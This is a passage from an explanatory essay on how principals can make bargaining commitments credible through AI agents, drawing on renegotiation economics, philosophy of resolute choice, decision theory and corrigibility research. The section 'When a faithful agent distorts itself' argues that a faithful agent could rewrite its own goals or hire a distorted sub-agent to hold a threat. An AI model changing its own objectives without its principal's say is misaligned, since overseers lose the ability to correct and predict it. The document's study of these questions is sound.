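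## Deciding who may call a commitment off

Suppose the rival has checked the order to refuse the poor split, believes it is genuine, and offers the poor split anyway. Both sides would now gain if someone lifted the order. If the principal can lift it herself, the rival has no reason to take it seriously.

Economists call this problem renegotiation, which means changing a contract or instruction after play has begun because the parties now prefer a different one. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) studied it in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, using a game with the same payoffs as the two-offer bargain. The principal hires an agent that cares only about money. The agent collects the bargain's payoff and gives the principal 2 if it accepted an offer or 0.5 if it refused.

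| Rival's offer | Agent's reply | Bargain pays | Agent hands over | Agent is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor split | accepts | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Poor split | refuses | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Good split | accepts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Good split | refuses | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent refuses the poor split because it loses 0.5 by refusing and 1 by accepting. It accepts the good split. A rival that expects these replies offers the good split, and the principal gets 2.

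Suppose the rival offers the poor split and the principal can see this. If the agent refuses, the principal gets 0.5 and the agent loses 0.5, for a total of zero. If the agent accepts, they have 1 to share. They could agree that the agent will accept and hand over the 1, leaving each of them 0.5 better off than under the old contract. When contract terms can cover everything that happens and the parties can change them freely, they will always find such a deal. The rival therefore offers the poor split, whether or not it saw the original contract.

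### When the principal cannot see the offer

The threat can survive if the principal sees only whether her agent accepted or refused. Suppose the agent reports the poor split and asks to pay her less than 2. It gains from accepting that split only if it pays her less than 1.5, because refusing would lose it only 0.5. But an agent offered the good split would also like to pay less than 1.5 and keep the difference. In the equilibrium that Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, the principal assumes that the rival made the good offer, so she rejects any request to pay her less than 2. The agent then refuses the poor split, so the rival offers the good one.

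The rival can't see the contract in this model, so the poor split is also an equilibrium, as it was with hidden contracts that nobody could change.

In a later version of the work, *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) point out that the threat fails if the parties can verify the rival's offer afterwards. The agent could then propose to hand over 1 if the records show a poor split and 2 if they show a good one, and the principal would have no reason to refuse. This matters for AI agents because their messages are easy to log. The principal's threat depended on her not knowing what the rival offered, so she undermines it if she keeps a reliable transcript, perhaps to check that her agent is behaving well.

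Ignorance doesn't protect every threat anyway. In a second game from the 2008 paper, the rival picks one of two options, say technical standards, and the agent then picks one too. If they both pick the rival's favourite, the rival gets 2 and the principal gets 1. If they both pick the principal's favourite, the rival gets 1 and the principal gets 2. If they pick differently, the rival and the principal get nothing. The principal would like an agent that always picks her favourite, since the rival would then have to pick it as well.

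To get this behaviour and keep the full 2 for herself, the principal must charge the agent 2 for picking her favourite and at least 3 for picking the rival's. Suppose the rival picks its own favourite regardless. If the agent then picks the principal's favourite, it earns nothing and loses 2. It therefore offers to pay her 2.5 whichever standard it picks, so that it can match the rival and lose only 1.5. She agrees, because she gets 2.5 instead of 2 whatever the rival has done, and the threat fails. In the bargain, by contrast, agreeing might have meant giving up the 2 she would have got from a good split.

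Gerratana and Koçkesen show that renegotiable contracts can still help in a class of games that includes take-it-or-leave-it bargaining and firms choosing their outputs one after the other. When firm 2 moved first in the quantity contest, firm 1 earned 1/64 with an honest agent and 1/16 with one irrevocably bound to flood the market. If firm 1 can't see firm 2's output and can renegotiate with its agent, their result implies that it can earn at most 1/36. Its gain over using an honest agent is then at most about a quarter of the gain from the irrevocable commitment.

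### Why an agent that is faithful act by act gives way

An agent that is faithful act by act accepts the poor split without needing a new contract. In every situation that could arise in the game, it makes the decision a paid agent and its principal would reach by renegotiating without friction, so the result for frictionless renegotiation applies to it too. The rival treats the agent as if the principal were playing in person, and the principal gains nothing from threats she would regret carrying out. She can still gain from refusals she would stand by at the time, such as those that build a reputation for later deals.

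With a faithful agent, the principal also loses the protection of not seeing the rival's offer. She rejected her paid agent's request because that agent had a reason to lie about the offer. A faithful agent has no such reason, so she would believe its report and let it accept. To use her ignorance as a commitment, she needs an agent whose interests partly conflict with hers. This is a point in favour of agents with different goals, though it depends on her staying ignorant.

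A faithful agent can instead help her arrange a penalty in advance, but someone may be able to waive it. For example, the deposit of 1.5 goes to charity if she accepts the poor split. If the charity can release her from this penalty, she can offer it 0.5 to do so. The charity then gets 0.5 instead of nothing, and she ends up with 0.5 instead of 0. The deposit is a believable commitment only if nobody who would profit from such a deal has the power to agree to it.

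### Replacing or buying off a distorted agent

A distorted agent seems to have an advantage here because it would still refuse after the rival had tested its commitment. But its principal would then want it to accept, and she may be able to bring that about.

The principal could pay the agent to accept the poor split. If the agent's scores are equivalent to money, an agent that scores that split at −1, as in the opening example, would need at least 1 to accept it, which is everything she would gain. An agent that scores it at only −0.5 would also refuse without payment, but she could pay it 0.6 to accept and still have 0.4 left. So a distortion that makes the agent refuse may still be too weak to stop the principal from paying it to accept.

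A person can't buy off an agent that wants nothing she has. *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints* (Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, 1993) studies contracts between parties who can't transfer benefits to each other. In some games, these contracts still work as commitments even though both parties can see the rival's move and then renegotiate.

With software, the principal seldom needs to pay. If the distortion is one line in a system prompt, she can delete it. If it is in the model's weights, she can retrain the model or give the negotiation to another one. Suppose switching agents costs her c. When offered a poor split, she will switch if c is less than 1, and a rival that knows this will make the poor offer. The threat to refuse is believable only if c is more than 1, and a lock on a faithful agent would work just as well if it cost that much to remove. The idea that the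 ability to commit comes from the cost of conceding goes back to Schelling, and Dutta builds a model of bargaining around it in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*.

Delay can also make conceding less attractive. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics consider a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. The time this takes preserves part of the commitment effect, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. Similarly, if retraining an agent takes a week and the rival's offer lapses tomorrow, retraining can't reverse the agent's refusal in time. But the rival must also believe that the principal has no faithful model ready to take over and can't accept the offer herself, which is hard to prove when models are easy to copy.

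### Other frictions that keep a contract in force

Private information can protect a contract from renegotiation even when everyone can see the competitor's move. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) examines a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. If the firm and its workers know the same facts, the contract is useless, because they will rewrite it once the competitor has entered. But if one of them has private information, the contract can hold the firm to a higher output than it would otherwise choose after entry.

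An entry game in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* helps to explain why. The competitor gains 2 from entering if the established firm accommodates it and loses 1 if the firm fights. The remaining figures are illustrative. Fighting costs the firm 1 if its production costs are low and 4 if they are high. Only the firm learns which, and everyone else puts the chance of low costs at 70 per cent. The firm signs a contract to pay a bank 3.8 if it accommodates, so it would fight if its costs are low and accommodate if they are high. The competitor expects 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 from entering, so it stays out.

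If the competitor entered anyway, a firm with low costs would pay the bank up to 1 to waive the penalty. But a firm with high costs would ask for the same waiver, and the bank expects to collect 0.3 × 3.8 = 1.14 if it keeps the contract, so it refuses. If the penalty were large enough to make the firm fight whatever its costs, the bank would never expect to collect it and would waive it for almost any payment.

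When rivals can see contracts of this kind, the good outcome no longer depends on their expectations. *Commitment without Reputation* shows that the player who moves second then gets the best payoff available from any strategy that survives renegotiation.

In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that principals announce publicly but can then rewrite in secret, in games where the agents have private information and both sides move at once. Whether the announcement still affects the rival depends on whether each side does more or less when its opponent does more, and on whether one side's activity helps or harms its opponent.

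In *Credible Delegation*, Corts and Neher (2003) found that renegotiable contracts can also commit a principal who divides the work among several separately owned agent firms. Each firm has to consider how the principal might later change the others' contracts, which limits the terms it will accept.

The timing of renegotiation also matters. In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the owners of two firms that compete on quantity can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can use them to coordinate on any market equilibrium that pays at least as much as ordinary strategic delegation. In the quantity contest, that would include every equal division from 1/50 each up to the cartel's 1/32 each. A principal can therefore revise a commitment while she drafts it, as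 long as she can no longer change it when the rival responds.

### Agents that must accept correction

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines corrigibility as an agent's willingness to let authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down, and calls it a foundational safety property. Developers can train for it directly. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) gives examples of how such an agent should behave. When its principal orders it to shut off, the agent considers warning her about the consequences, but shuts off without protest because it is confident that she understands them. When she tells it to shut down while it is painting her car, it asks if it can put the paint away first.

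In the two-offer bargain, an agent like this might remind its principal why she had told it to refuse the poor split. If she still told it to accept, it would accept. An agent that always obeys the latest instruction can't keep a commitment once its principal tells it to stop, and a rival that knows this will offer the poor split.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. This distinction helps if the rival tries to give the agent orders, but not if the order to give way comes from the principal, whose authority is legitimate.

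A principal's power to shut an agent down weakens this commitment less than her power to redirect the agent. An agent that is switched off cannot accept a poor split, so the offer lapses and the rival gets 0, as after a refusal. Shutdown undermines the threat only if the principal can then accept the offer herself or through another agent. Shutdown does undo a commitment that requires continued action, such as a price war, because she can end the war by switching off the agent.

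The person who would gain from giving way need not be the only one able to correct the agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the user may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour. A user could give up the power to accept the poor split while the developer could still stop or retrain the agent. The developer has no direct stake in the bargain, though it may still want to please a paying customer.

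Requirements for human approval can conflict with commitment in a similar way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a principal explicitly approve irreversible or high-value transactions, and that contracts or platforms set cancellation periods for high-value commitments. It also lists binding devices that let agents make enforceable promises. These measures are compatible if the principal approves the commitment before the rival moves. If she has to approve each reply to an offer, she will see the poor split and accept it. A cancellation period must also end before the rival chooses its offer, because the principal can withdraw until the period ends.

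### Putting the binding outside the agent

The best reply to this problem is to leave the agent open to correction and enforce the commitment from outside it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that if a commitment depends on modifying an agent's weights, the user can shut the agent down. An escrow account or a smart contract (a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically) doesn't have this weakness. The principal authorises the arrangement in advance, and the agent continues to obey her. If she later tells it to accept the poor split, it tries to, but either the arrangement blocks the deal or she forfeits her deposit.

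*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that works along these lines. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to everything the contract covers. The Airlock allows each action only if the agent first supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most €2,000, and the Airlock separately holds €300 as the agency's payment. Once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock can pay the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

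Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's terms hold for any agent, even a malicious one, if assumptions about the Airlock and its tools are correct. An agent that accepts every correction could therefore run inside such a system. A term that forbade any deal worse than the good split would stop the agent from accepting the poor split, even if its principal ordered it to.

That term wouldn't stop the principal from phoning the rival and agreeing to the poor split herself. To prevent that, she would have to give up control of whatever she was selling, for example by placing it with a custodian that could release it only on the agreed terms.

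She also has to choose the other party to the contract carefully. A contract with the rival would be useless as a threat, because after a poor offer both of them would want to cancel it. A promise to the rival is different, since the rival benefits from enforcing it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that if principals could disavow their agents' unprofitable contracts, third parties could never rely on agents. The law therefore sets rules for when an agent's contract binds its principal. But a rival has no reason to go to court to make her refuse the rival's offer. To make a threat binding, she needs a contract with someone who wouldn't gain by releasing her, or a program that nobody can amend.

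Some commitments are hard to put outside the agent. An escrow account can penalise a firm for failing to produce 1/4, but it can't run the factory. It also can't make an agent argue forcefully or keep its principal's limits secret. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that smart contracts are useless for agreements about the physical world without a reliable digital source for the facts.

Outside enforcement also applies to mistaken commitments. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that it can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. An agent that misunderstands its user might commit her money to a project she doesn't support. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI commitments may leave people without recourse when the stakes are high.

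An independent arbiter could release the principal from a commitment that resulted from error or fraud, but not from one that she merely regretted. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests a similar arrangement, in which two users might agree to reverse a transaction if a third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other, that is, tricked it into ignoring its rules.

The threat can still work if release is possible. If the rival thinks the arbiter will release her with probability e after a poor offer, it expects 2e from the poor split and 1 from the good one, so it offers the good split as long as e is below 1/2. If the poor split were worth 10 to the rival instead of 2, e would have to be below 1/10. The rival may also try to bring about the conditions for release, so the arbiter should release her only on grounds that the rival can't create or fake.

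## Relying on the agent's resolve alone

Escrow accounts, locked programs and arbiters all take money or effort to set up. It would take less to send a faithful agent that refuses the poor split only because refusing was the best plan to adopt beforehand. This agent would have no deposit to lose and no later deals to protect. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent that reasons well could behave this way.

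### Intending what one will not want to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. Forming this intention might be right because so much is at stake, even though having it is wrong. Kavka argues that a rational and good person can't have this intention, and could get it only by deliberately corrupting himself.

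His toxin puzzle of 1983 raises the same problem without the moral question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) recounts it, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so the person can get it without drinking the toxin, and the rules forbid hypnotists and side bets. By the afternoon, the only effect of drinking would be the illness. Someone who sees this in advance will find it hard to form the intention.

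A faithful agent with no commitment device has a similar problem in the two-offer bargain, where it can benefit from intending to refuse the poor split but not from actually refusing it.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a disposition is rational if having it serves the agent's aims best, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. On this view, if becoming a refuser served an agent's aims best, the agent acts rationally when it refuses, even though accepting would bring in more.

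Gauthier later gave up part of this position. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help with his harvest and will get it only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will help in return. He is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, returning the favour would take work and bring him nothing. Gauthier thinks the farmer should still return it, because even after doing so he is better off than if he had never given the assurance. For the same reason, Gauthier would drink the toxin.

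Threats usually fail this test. An agent that refuses the poor split gets 0 for its principal, who would have got 1 if it had never committed to refusing. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a failed threat is normally irrational, and that a rational agent that knows this can't sincerely make the threat. He acknowledges that this undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Suppose an agent refuses every poor split in ten separate bargains, and seven rivals foresee this and make the good offer. The policy brings in 14, compared with 10 for always accepting, so by Gauthier's test the agent should refuse the three poor offers, even if one comes in the final bargain. Unlike concern for reputation, this reason for refusing doesn't depend on later rivals hearing about it. But if six of the ten rivals had made the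 poor offer, the policy would have brought in only 8, and the agent should give way. Gauthier also rules out "apocalyptic" threats, where a single failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended resolve as a general feature of good planning. In his terminology, a sophisticated chooser adopts only plans that it predicts it will later want to carry out, while a resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), the online version of a chapter from McClennen's 1990 book, describes one disadvantage of being sophisticated. An entrepreneur can sometimes charge a sophisticated chooser a modest fee for services it could have done better without, whatever happened. In the two-offer bargain, a sophisticated agent might pay 0.1 for a lock and bring its principal 1.9. A resolute agent would bring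 her 2, provided the rival recognised its resolve.

McClennen's argument less clearly covers a threat that has failed. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he requires a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. Drinking the toxin meets this requirement, since the plan has made the drinker a million dollars richer. Refusing the poor split in a single bargain seems not to, because by then the plan has brought the principal nothing.

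Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, considers it important whether the agent would regret having followed its plan. An agent that refused a poor split would have a loss of 1 to regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no general agreement that even drinking the toxin is rational. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a rational intention to drink it doesn't make drinking it rational.

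Several of the best-known defenders of resolve offer little support for it when the commitment is a threat, which is the case that matters here. Their arguments work much better for promises. When a promise succeeds, the other side has done its part, and the principal has already gained something that makes keeping her word worthwhile overall. A threat has to be carried out only if it has failed, so she has no such gain to justify carrying it out.

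### Parfit's objection

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all whether or not he opens it, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit denies that this makes the man's behaviour under its influence rational. He calls the case "rational irrationality".

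In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a later reply to Gauthier, Parfit (2001) adds that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber is already convinced, so burning them does nothing to persuade him, but it results from a disposition that is saving the man's life. On Gauthier's original view, the act would be rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

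Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the bargain. Two people live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The second becomes someone who ignores all threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Gauthier's original view implied that it was rational to keep the coconut and die. His revised view avoids this if ignoring threats has turned out badly overall, but Parfit changes the story so that the same disposition had once saved the person's life. Its past benefits then outweigh its costs, so the revised view also implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die.

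The objection also applies to the agent with ten bargains. When the last poor split arrives, the agent has earned 14 and would have 15 if it accepted. It keeps the 14 either way, so it is hard to see why those earlier gains should be a reason to give up the last 1.

One reply is that an agent does better if it believes that refusing is rational. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful without being true. A demon might reward people for believing that rational acts require wearing a pink bow tie, but the reward wouldn't make that belief true.

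Parfit's argument leaves open the possibility that an agent could be built to refuse, but it shows that an agent's good reasons for becoming a refuser may not persuade it to refuse when the time comes. If Parfit is right, an agent that reconsiders each decision on its merits will accept the poor split unless something like the drug has changed it first.

### Choosing a policy by the principal's own payoffs

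Two newer theories drop the assumption that a good decision is always the best act available at the moment. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent considers whole policies, each of which assigns a response to everything it might observe, and rates them by

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π).

Here π is a policy, w is a way the world might be, P(w) is the probability the agent gave w before observing anything, and U(w, π) is the payoff if the agent follows π in that world. The agent picks the policy with the highest total and keeps to it whatever it then observes. For a faithful agent, U is the principal's own utility, so the poor split still counts as 1.

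Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, arrive at similar advice by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function. A rival who forecasts the agent's reply by working through the agent's reasoning is computing the same function. The agent therefore asks what would happen if the function gave a particular output wherever anyone computes it. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the outputs are again whole policies.

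In the two-offer bargain, there are four policies. Suppose first that the rival foresees the agent's policy perfectly.

| Policy | Rival offers | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both splits | poor split | 1 |
| Refuse only the poor split | good split | 2 |
| Refuse only the good split | poor split | 1 |
| Refuse both | either | 0 |

Both theories choose the second policy. An agent deciding act by act never compares these rows, and it ends up with the first policy.

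Suppose that only a fraction r of rivals foresee the agent's policy, while the rest offer everyone the poor split, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. Refusing the poor split earns 2r on average and accepting it earns 1, so an agent that chooses a policy refuses if r is above 1/2. With r = 0.8, it averages 1.6, although it gets nothing in the one bargain out of five where it is offered the poor split and refuses. An agent deciding act by act would take the 1 in those bargains, but it would average only 1 overall.

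### Criticisms and replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects with a case of blackmail. A man can either pay hush money or expose the blackmailer, and exposure would ruin them both. Under functional decision theory, he should not pay, because people known not to pay are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. Similarly, an agent that has already been offered the poor split can't get the good split by refusing.

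William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with higher stakes. A person must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand one is free but visibly contains a bomb. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right-hand box, and her predictions are wrong about once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box despite the bomb, since people who would do so almost always find it empty and save $100.

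Defenders reply that critics have picked the rare case in which a good policy turns out badly, and that we should expect the policy to do better across all the cases it might face. More examples like these are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because it is about what to evaluate. But a principal who sends an agent before the rival moves is choosing a decision procedure, and average performance is a natural standard for that choice. She can want an agent that will refuse even if she hasn't decided whether refusing would be rational.

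A second reply relies on simulation. A rival with a copy of the agent's software can present the copy with a poor offer and see what it does. An agent facing a poor offer may therefore be the copy, in which case refusing will get the principal the good split. This is a real possibility for software, but the reply fails when the agent can tell that the offer is genuine.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether a predictor is computing the same function as the agent. The rival in the bargain might run the agent's code, or might only know that most agents sold by a certain company give way. In the second case, the forecast can be right about most agents, but this agent's private resolve has almost no effect on it. So r can be low even when rivals predict agents' replies very well. A principal can rely on resolve only if rivals would have made a different forecast had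 her agent been different.

### Resolve or a taste for refusing

An agent that refuses a poor split worth 1 to its principal looks much like one that dislikes poor splits. McClennen (1988) discusses a version of this worry in a footnote to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. On his account, a resolute agent never acts against its preferences among the actions available to it, but it does not maximise its preferences over outcomes considered separately. So the plan changes which action the agent prefers without changing how it ranks the outcomes, whereas a distorted objective changes the ranking.

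The table below lists situations that would reveal the difference between a resolute agent and a distorted one. The resolute agent chooses its policy by the principal's true payoffs, while the distorted agent scores the poor split at −1. Each agent knows which situation it is in, except in the second row, where the resolute agent can't pick out the mistaken rival in advance.

| Situation | Act-by-act agent gets | Resolute agent gets | Distorted agent gets |
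|---|---|---|---|
| The rival foresees the agent's reply | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A rival that usually foresees replies makes the poor offer by mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival offers everyone the poor split and could not have foreseen the reply | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The rival's costs have risen, so it would rather have no deal than make the good offer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A random draw, with no rival involved, produces the poor split | 1 | 1 | 0 |

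The resolute agent refuses only where a policy of refusing could have led to a better offer. The distorted agent refuses in every case, and would give up as much as 1 point of its own score to turn a guaranteed poor split into nothing. The last row is the cleanest test because it removes every strategic reason to refuse, so an agent that still turns down the 1 wants to refuse for its own sake.

"Refusal no longer influences anyone" can mean two things here. In the second row, the agent's reply can't change the offer its rival has already made, but the process that produced the offer normally responds to the agent's policy. In the last three rows, no policy of the agent's could have produced the good split. Resolve requires refusal only in the first case, which is also where Schwarz and Parfit object to it.

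Rivals can exploit the agent's judgement about which situation it is in. If it accepts poor splits from rivals that can't foresee its reply, a clever rival may send a crude program that offers everyone the poor split. The agent should then have a policy of refusing offers from rivals that made themselves unable to foresee its reply in order to exploit it, and of checking any claim about rising costs. An agent with distorted goals doesn't need to make these judgements, so it may be the safer choice against rivals that are good at disguise. Two resolute agents may also hold out against each other.

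Changes in the facts raise a harder question about faithfulness. Gauthier gives an example in which helping a neighbour in return for help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the agent and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0. Working alone is worth 5. The neighbour will help only in return for an unconditional assurance, which is worth 6.4 on average to an agent that keeps its word. If the agent is then unlucky, an updateless agent keeps its word and gets 0, although breaking it would bring 10. Under Gauthier's simple test, the agent would no longer be bound, because it would have done better never to give the assurance. But the plan already allowed for bad luck, so an agent faithful to the plan should keep its word.

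Suppose instead that the principal already knew about the bad luck when she engaged the agent. An agent that reasoned as if the bad luck were still unknown might give up the 10 for the sake of possibilities she had already ruled out. She would never have chosen this plan. To stay faithful, an updateless agent should reason from what she knew when she engaged it.

Within that limit, the resolute agent is still faithful. It values every outcome as its principal does, and gives up a payoff only under a policy she would have chosen. It is faithful to the plan as a whole, and in the second row of the table she will probably wish it were faithful act by act instead (and may overrule it, if she has kept the power to). An agent with a sufficiently detailed distorted objective could give the same answers in all five rows, for example if the objective penalised poor splits only from rivals that could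 have foreseen a refusal. The two agents might still differ in a situation that the objective's designer had left out.

### When a faithful agent distorts itself

An agent that is faithful in each act may decide to change its own goals. If it can visibly rewrite its score for the poor split from 1 to −1 before the rival moves, its principal will get 2 instead of 1. A faithful agent would therefore rewrite the score, even though it would no longer be faithful afterwards, just as it can be rational to take Parfit's drug, which makes a person irrational.

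A rewritten goal may not wear off as the drug does. An agent that now scores the poor split at −1 has no reason of its own to restore the old score, since its future self would then accept outcomes it currently dislikes. A careful agent would build an expiry date into the change before making it. It would also make the change as narrow as possible, to avoid the equivalent of burning the manuscripts.

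Hiring a sub-agent with distorted goals achieves much the same thing with less risk. The faithful agent keeps its goals and gives a tough negotiator sole authority to answer this one offer, as Row does with the delegate in Schelling's game. If the negotiator charges 0.3, the principal gets 1.7. Until the offer lapses, the faithful agent must give up its own power to accept it, but it can dismiss the negotiator afterwards.

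These possibilities weaken the claim that a principal should start with distorted goals. A capable faithful agent that can modify itself or hire others can reserve distortion for cases where it helps. The principal may still have to distort the agent's goals herself if rivals form their expectations before the agent can act, or if she doesn't want it to be able to rewrite itself.

Self-modification also differs from functional decision theory in timing. Suppose a rival studied the agent's code yesterday, correctly predicted that it would accept, and has now offered the poor split. An act-by-act agent gains nothing by rewriting itself today to refuse this offer, though the rewrite may help with later rivals. An agent that had always followed functional decision theory would already have been disposed to refuse when the rival read its code.

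### How language models reason about such problems

Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested language models on problems of this kind in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. The models differed considerably in which theory they favoured, and the more capable ones tended to favour evidential decision theory.

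That result doesn't imply that capable models would refuse the poor split. An agent following evidential decision theory conditions on everything it has observed. Once the poor offer has arrived, refusing is no longer evidence of a good one, so the agent accepts. To refuse, a model would have to choose by policy.

Models do sometimes refuse low offers, but perhaps for reasons other than resolve. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) had models play named people in the ultimatum game. The largest model tended to accept fair offers and reject very unequal ones, much as human players do. It was imitating people who may dislike unfair treatment, so its refusals are no evidence of resolve. A model's announcement that it will refuse is not good evidence either, given the broken promises that Shi and colleagues recorded.

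A developer could distinguish between the explanations by offering a model the same poor split from three sources: a rival that has read the model's instructions, a rival that offers everyone the same terms, and a random draw. A resolute model would refuse only the first. A model with a preference for fairness or a distorted objective might refuse all three, and a model that decides each act separately would accept them all.

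## Providing for circumstances that cannot be listed in advance

The order "refuse the poor split" is complete only because the rival in the two-offer bargain can propose nothing else. Suppose the rival could add three years of free repairs, worth 2 to the principal, to the poor split. If the order covers every package that contains the poor split, the agent turns down a deal worth 3. If it covers only the bare split, the rival can evade it by adding a free pen. An agent that scores the poor split at −1 needs no instructions about such additions, because it can score any package as a whole.

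The repairs are an unforeseen circumstance, since nobody thought of them when writing the order. Other circumstances can be foreseen but not verified. For example, the principal and her agent may both know that a market has collapsed, but they can't make an enforceable rule depend on the collapse if no court or escrow company can confirm it.

### Anger and guilt

People had ways of committing themselves long before they had contracts. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, models tastes that persist because they bind people to acts that will later look unattractive. In his example, a blush may embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but a known blusher has a great advantage wherever others need to trust him.

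Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, applies the idea to anger. A thief wants a briefcase worth $200. Its owner could recover it in court, but would lose $300 in earnings by going. The thief will take the briefcase if he expects the owner to compare these sums, but not if he expects him to be furious. The owner could instead announce in advance that he will sue over the briefcase, but he would also have to think of his umbrella, his parking space and the colleague who takes credit for his work, all of which anger covers without a list.

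In the terms used here, anger is a distorted objective, because an angry owner actually prefers to sue. It is also imprecise, since people get angry about accidents and about wrongs that no reputation could have deterred. And it deters only people who can anticipate it. A blush is good evidence because people can't produce or suppress it at will, but a language model can easily write an indignant message whatever it does next.

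### The temptation to surprise

Monetary economists have compared changed goals with fixed rules in much more detail. Workers and firms set wages and prices based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, output rises for a while, so a central bank is tempted to create more inflation than people expect. People anticipate this, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra output, a result economists call inflation bias.

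Let π be inflation, πe the inflation people expect, and x output measured from its normal level. Output depends on unexpected inflation and on a shock s with mean 0 and variance 1, so x = π − πe + s. Society would like no inflation and x = 1, and its loss is π² + (x − 1)². People form their expectations before the shock, and the bank chooses inflation after seeing it.

A faithful banker who decides afresh each time takes expectations as given. The loss is smallest where π + (π − πe + s − 1) = 0, so the banker chooses π = (1 + πe − s)/2. People expect the average of this, so πe = (1 + πe)/2, which gives πe = 1. Inflation is then 1 − s/2, output is s/2, and the expected loss is 2.5.

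A fixed rule of zero inflation removes the bias, but the whole shock falls on output, and the expected loss is 2. A full rule would set inflation at −s/2, which keeps average inflation at zero and splits each shock equally between inflation and output. Its expected loss is 1.5, the lowest possible here.

| Arrangement | Loss from average output being 1 too low | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
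|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful banker, deciding afresh | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rogoff's banker | 1 | 0.095 | 0.640 | 1.735 |
| Full rule | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

No arrangement avoids the first loss, because nobody can surprise the public on average. The arrangements differ in how well they control average inflation and respond to shocks.

### A banker who cares less about output

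Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who does not share society's objective and puts too much weight on controlling inflation. Suppose the banker minimises π² + w(x − 1)², where w is less than 1. By the same steps as before, average inflation is w, output is s/(1 + w), and society's expected loss is

1 + w² + (1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

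The loss is 2.5 when w = 1, as with the faithful banker, and 2 when w = 0, as with the fixed rule. It is lowest, at about 1.73, when w is about 0.31.

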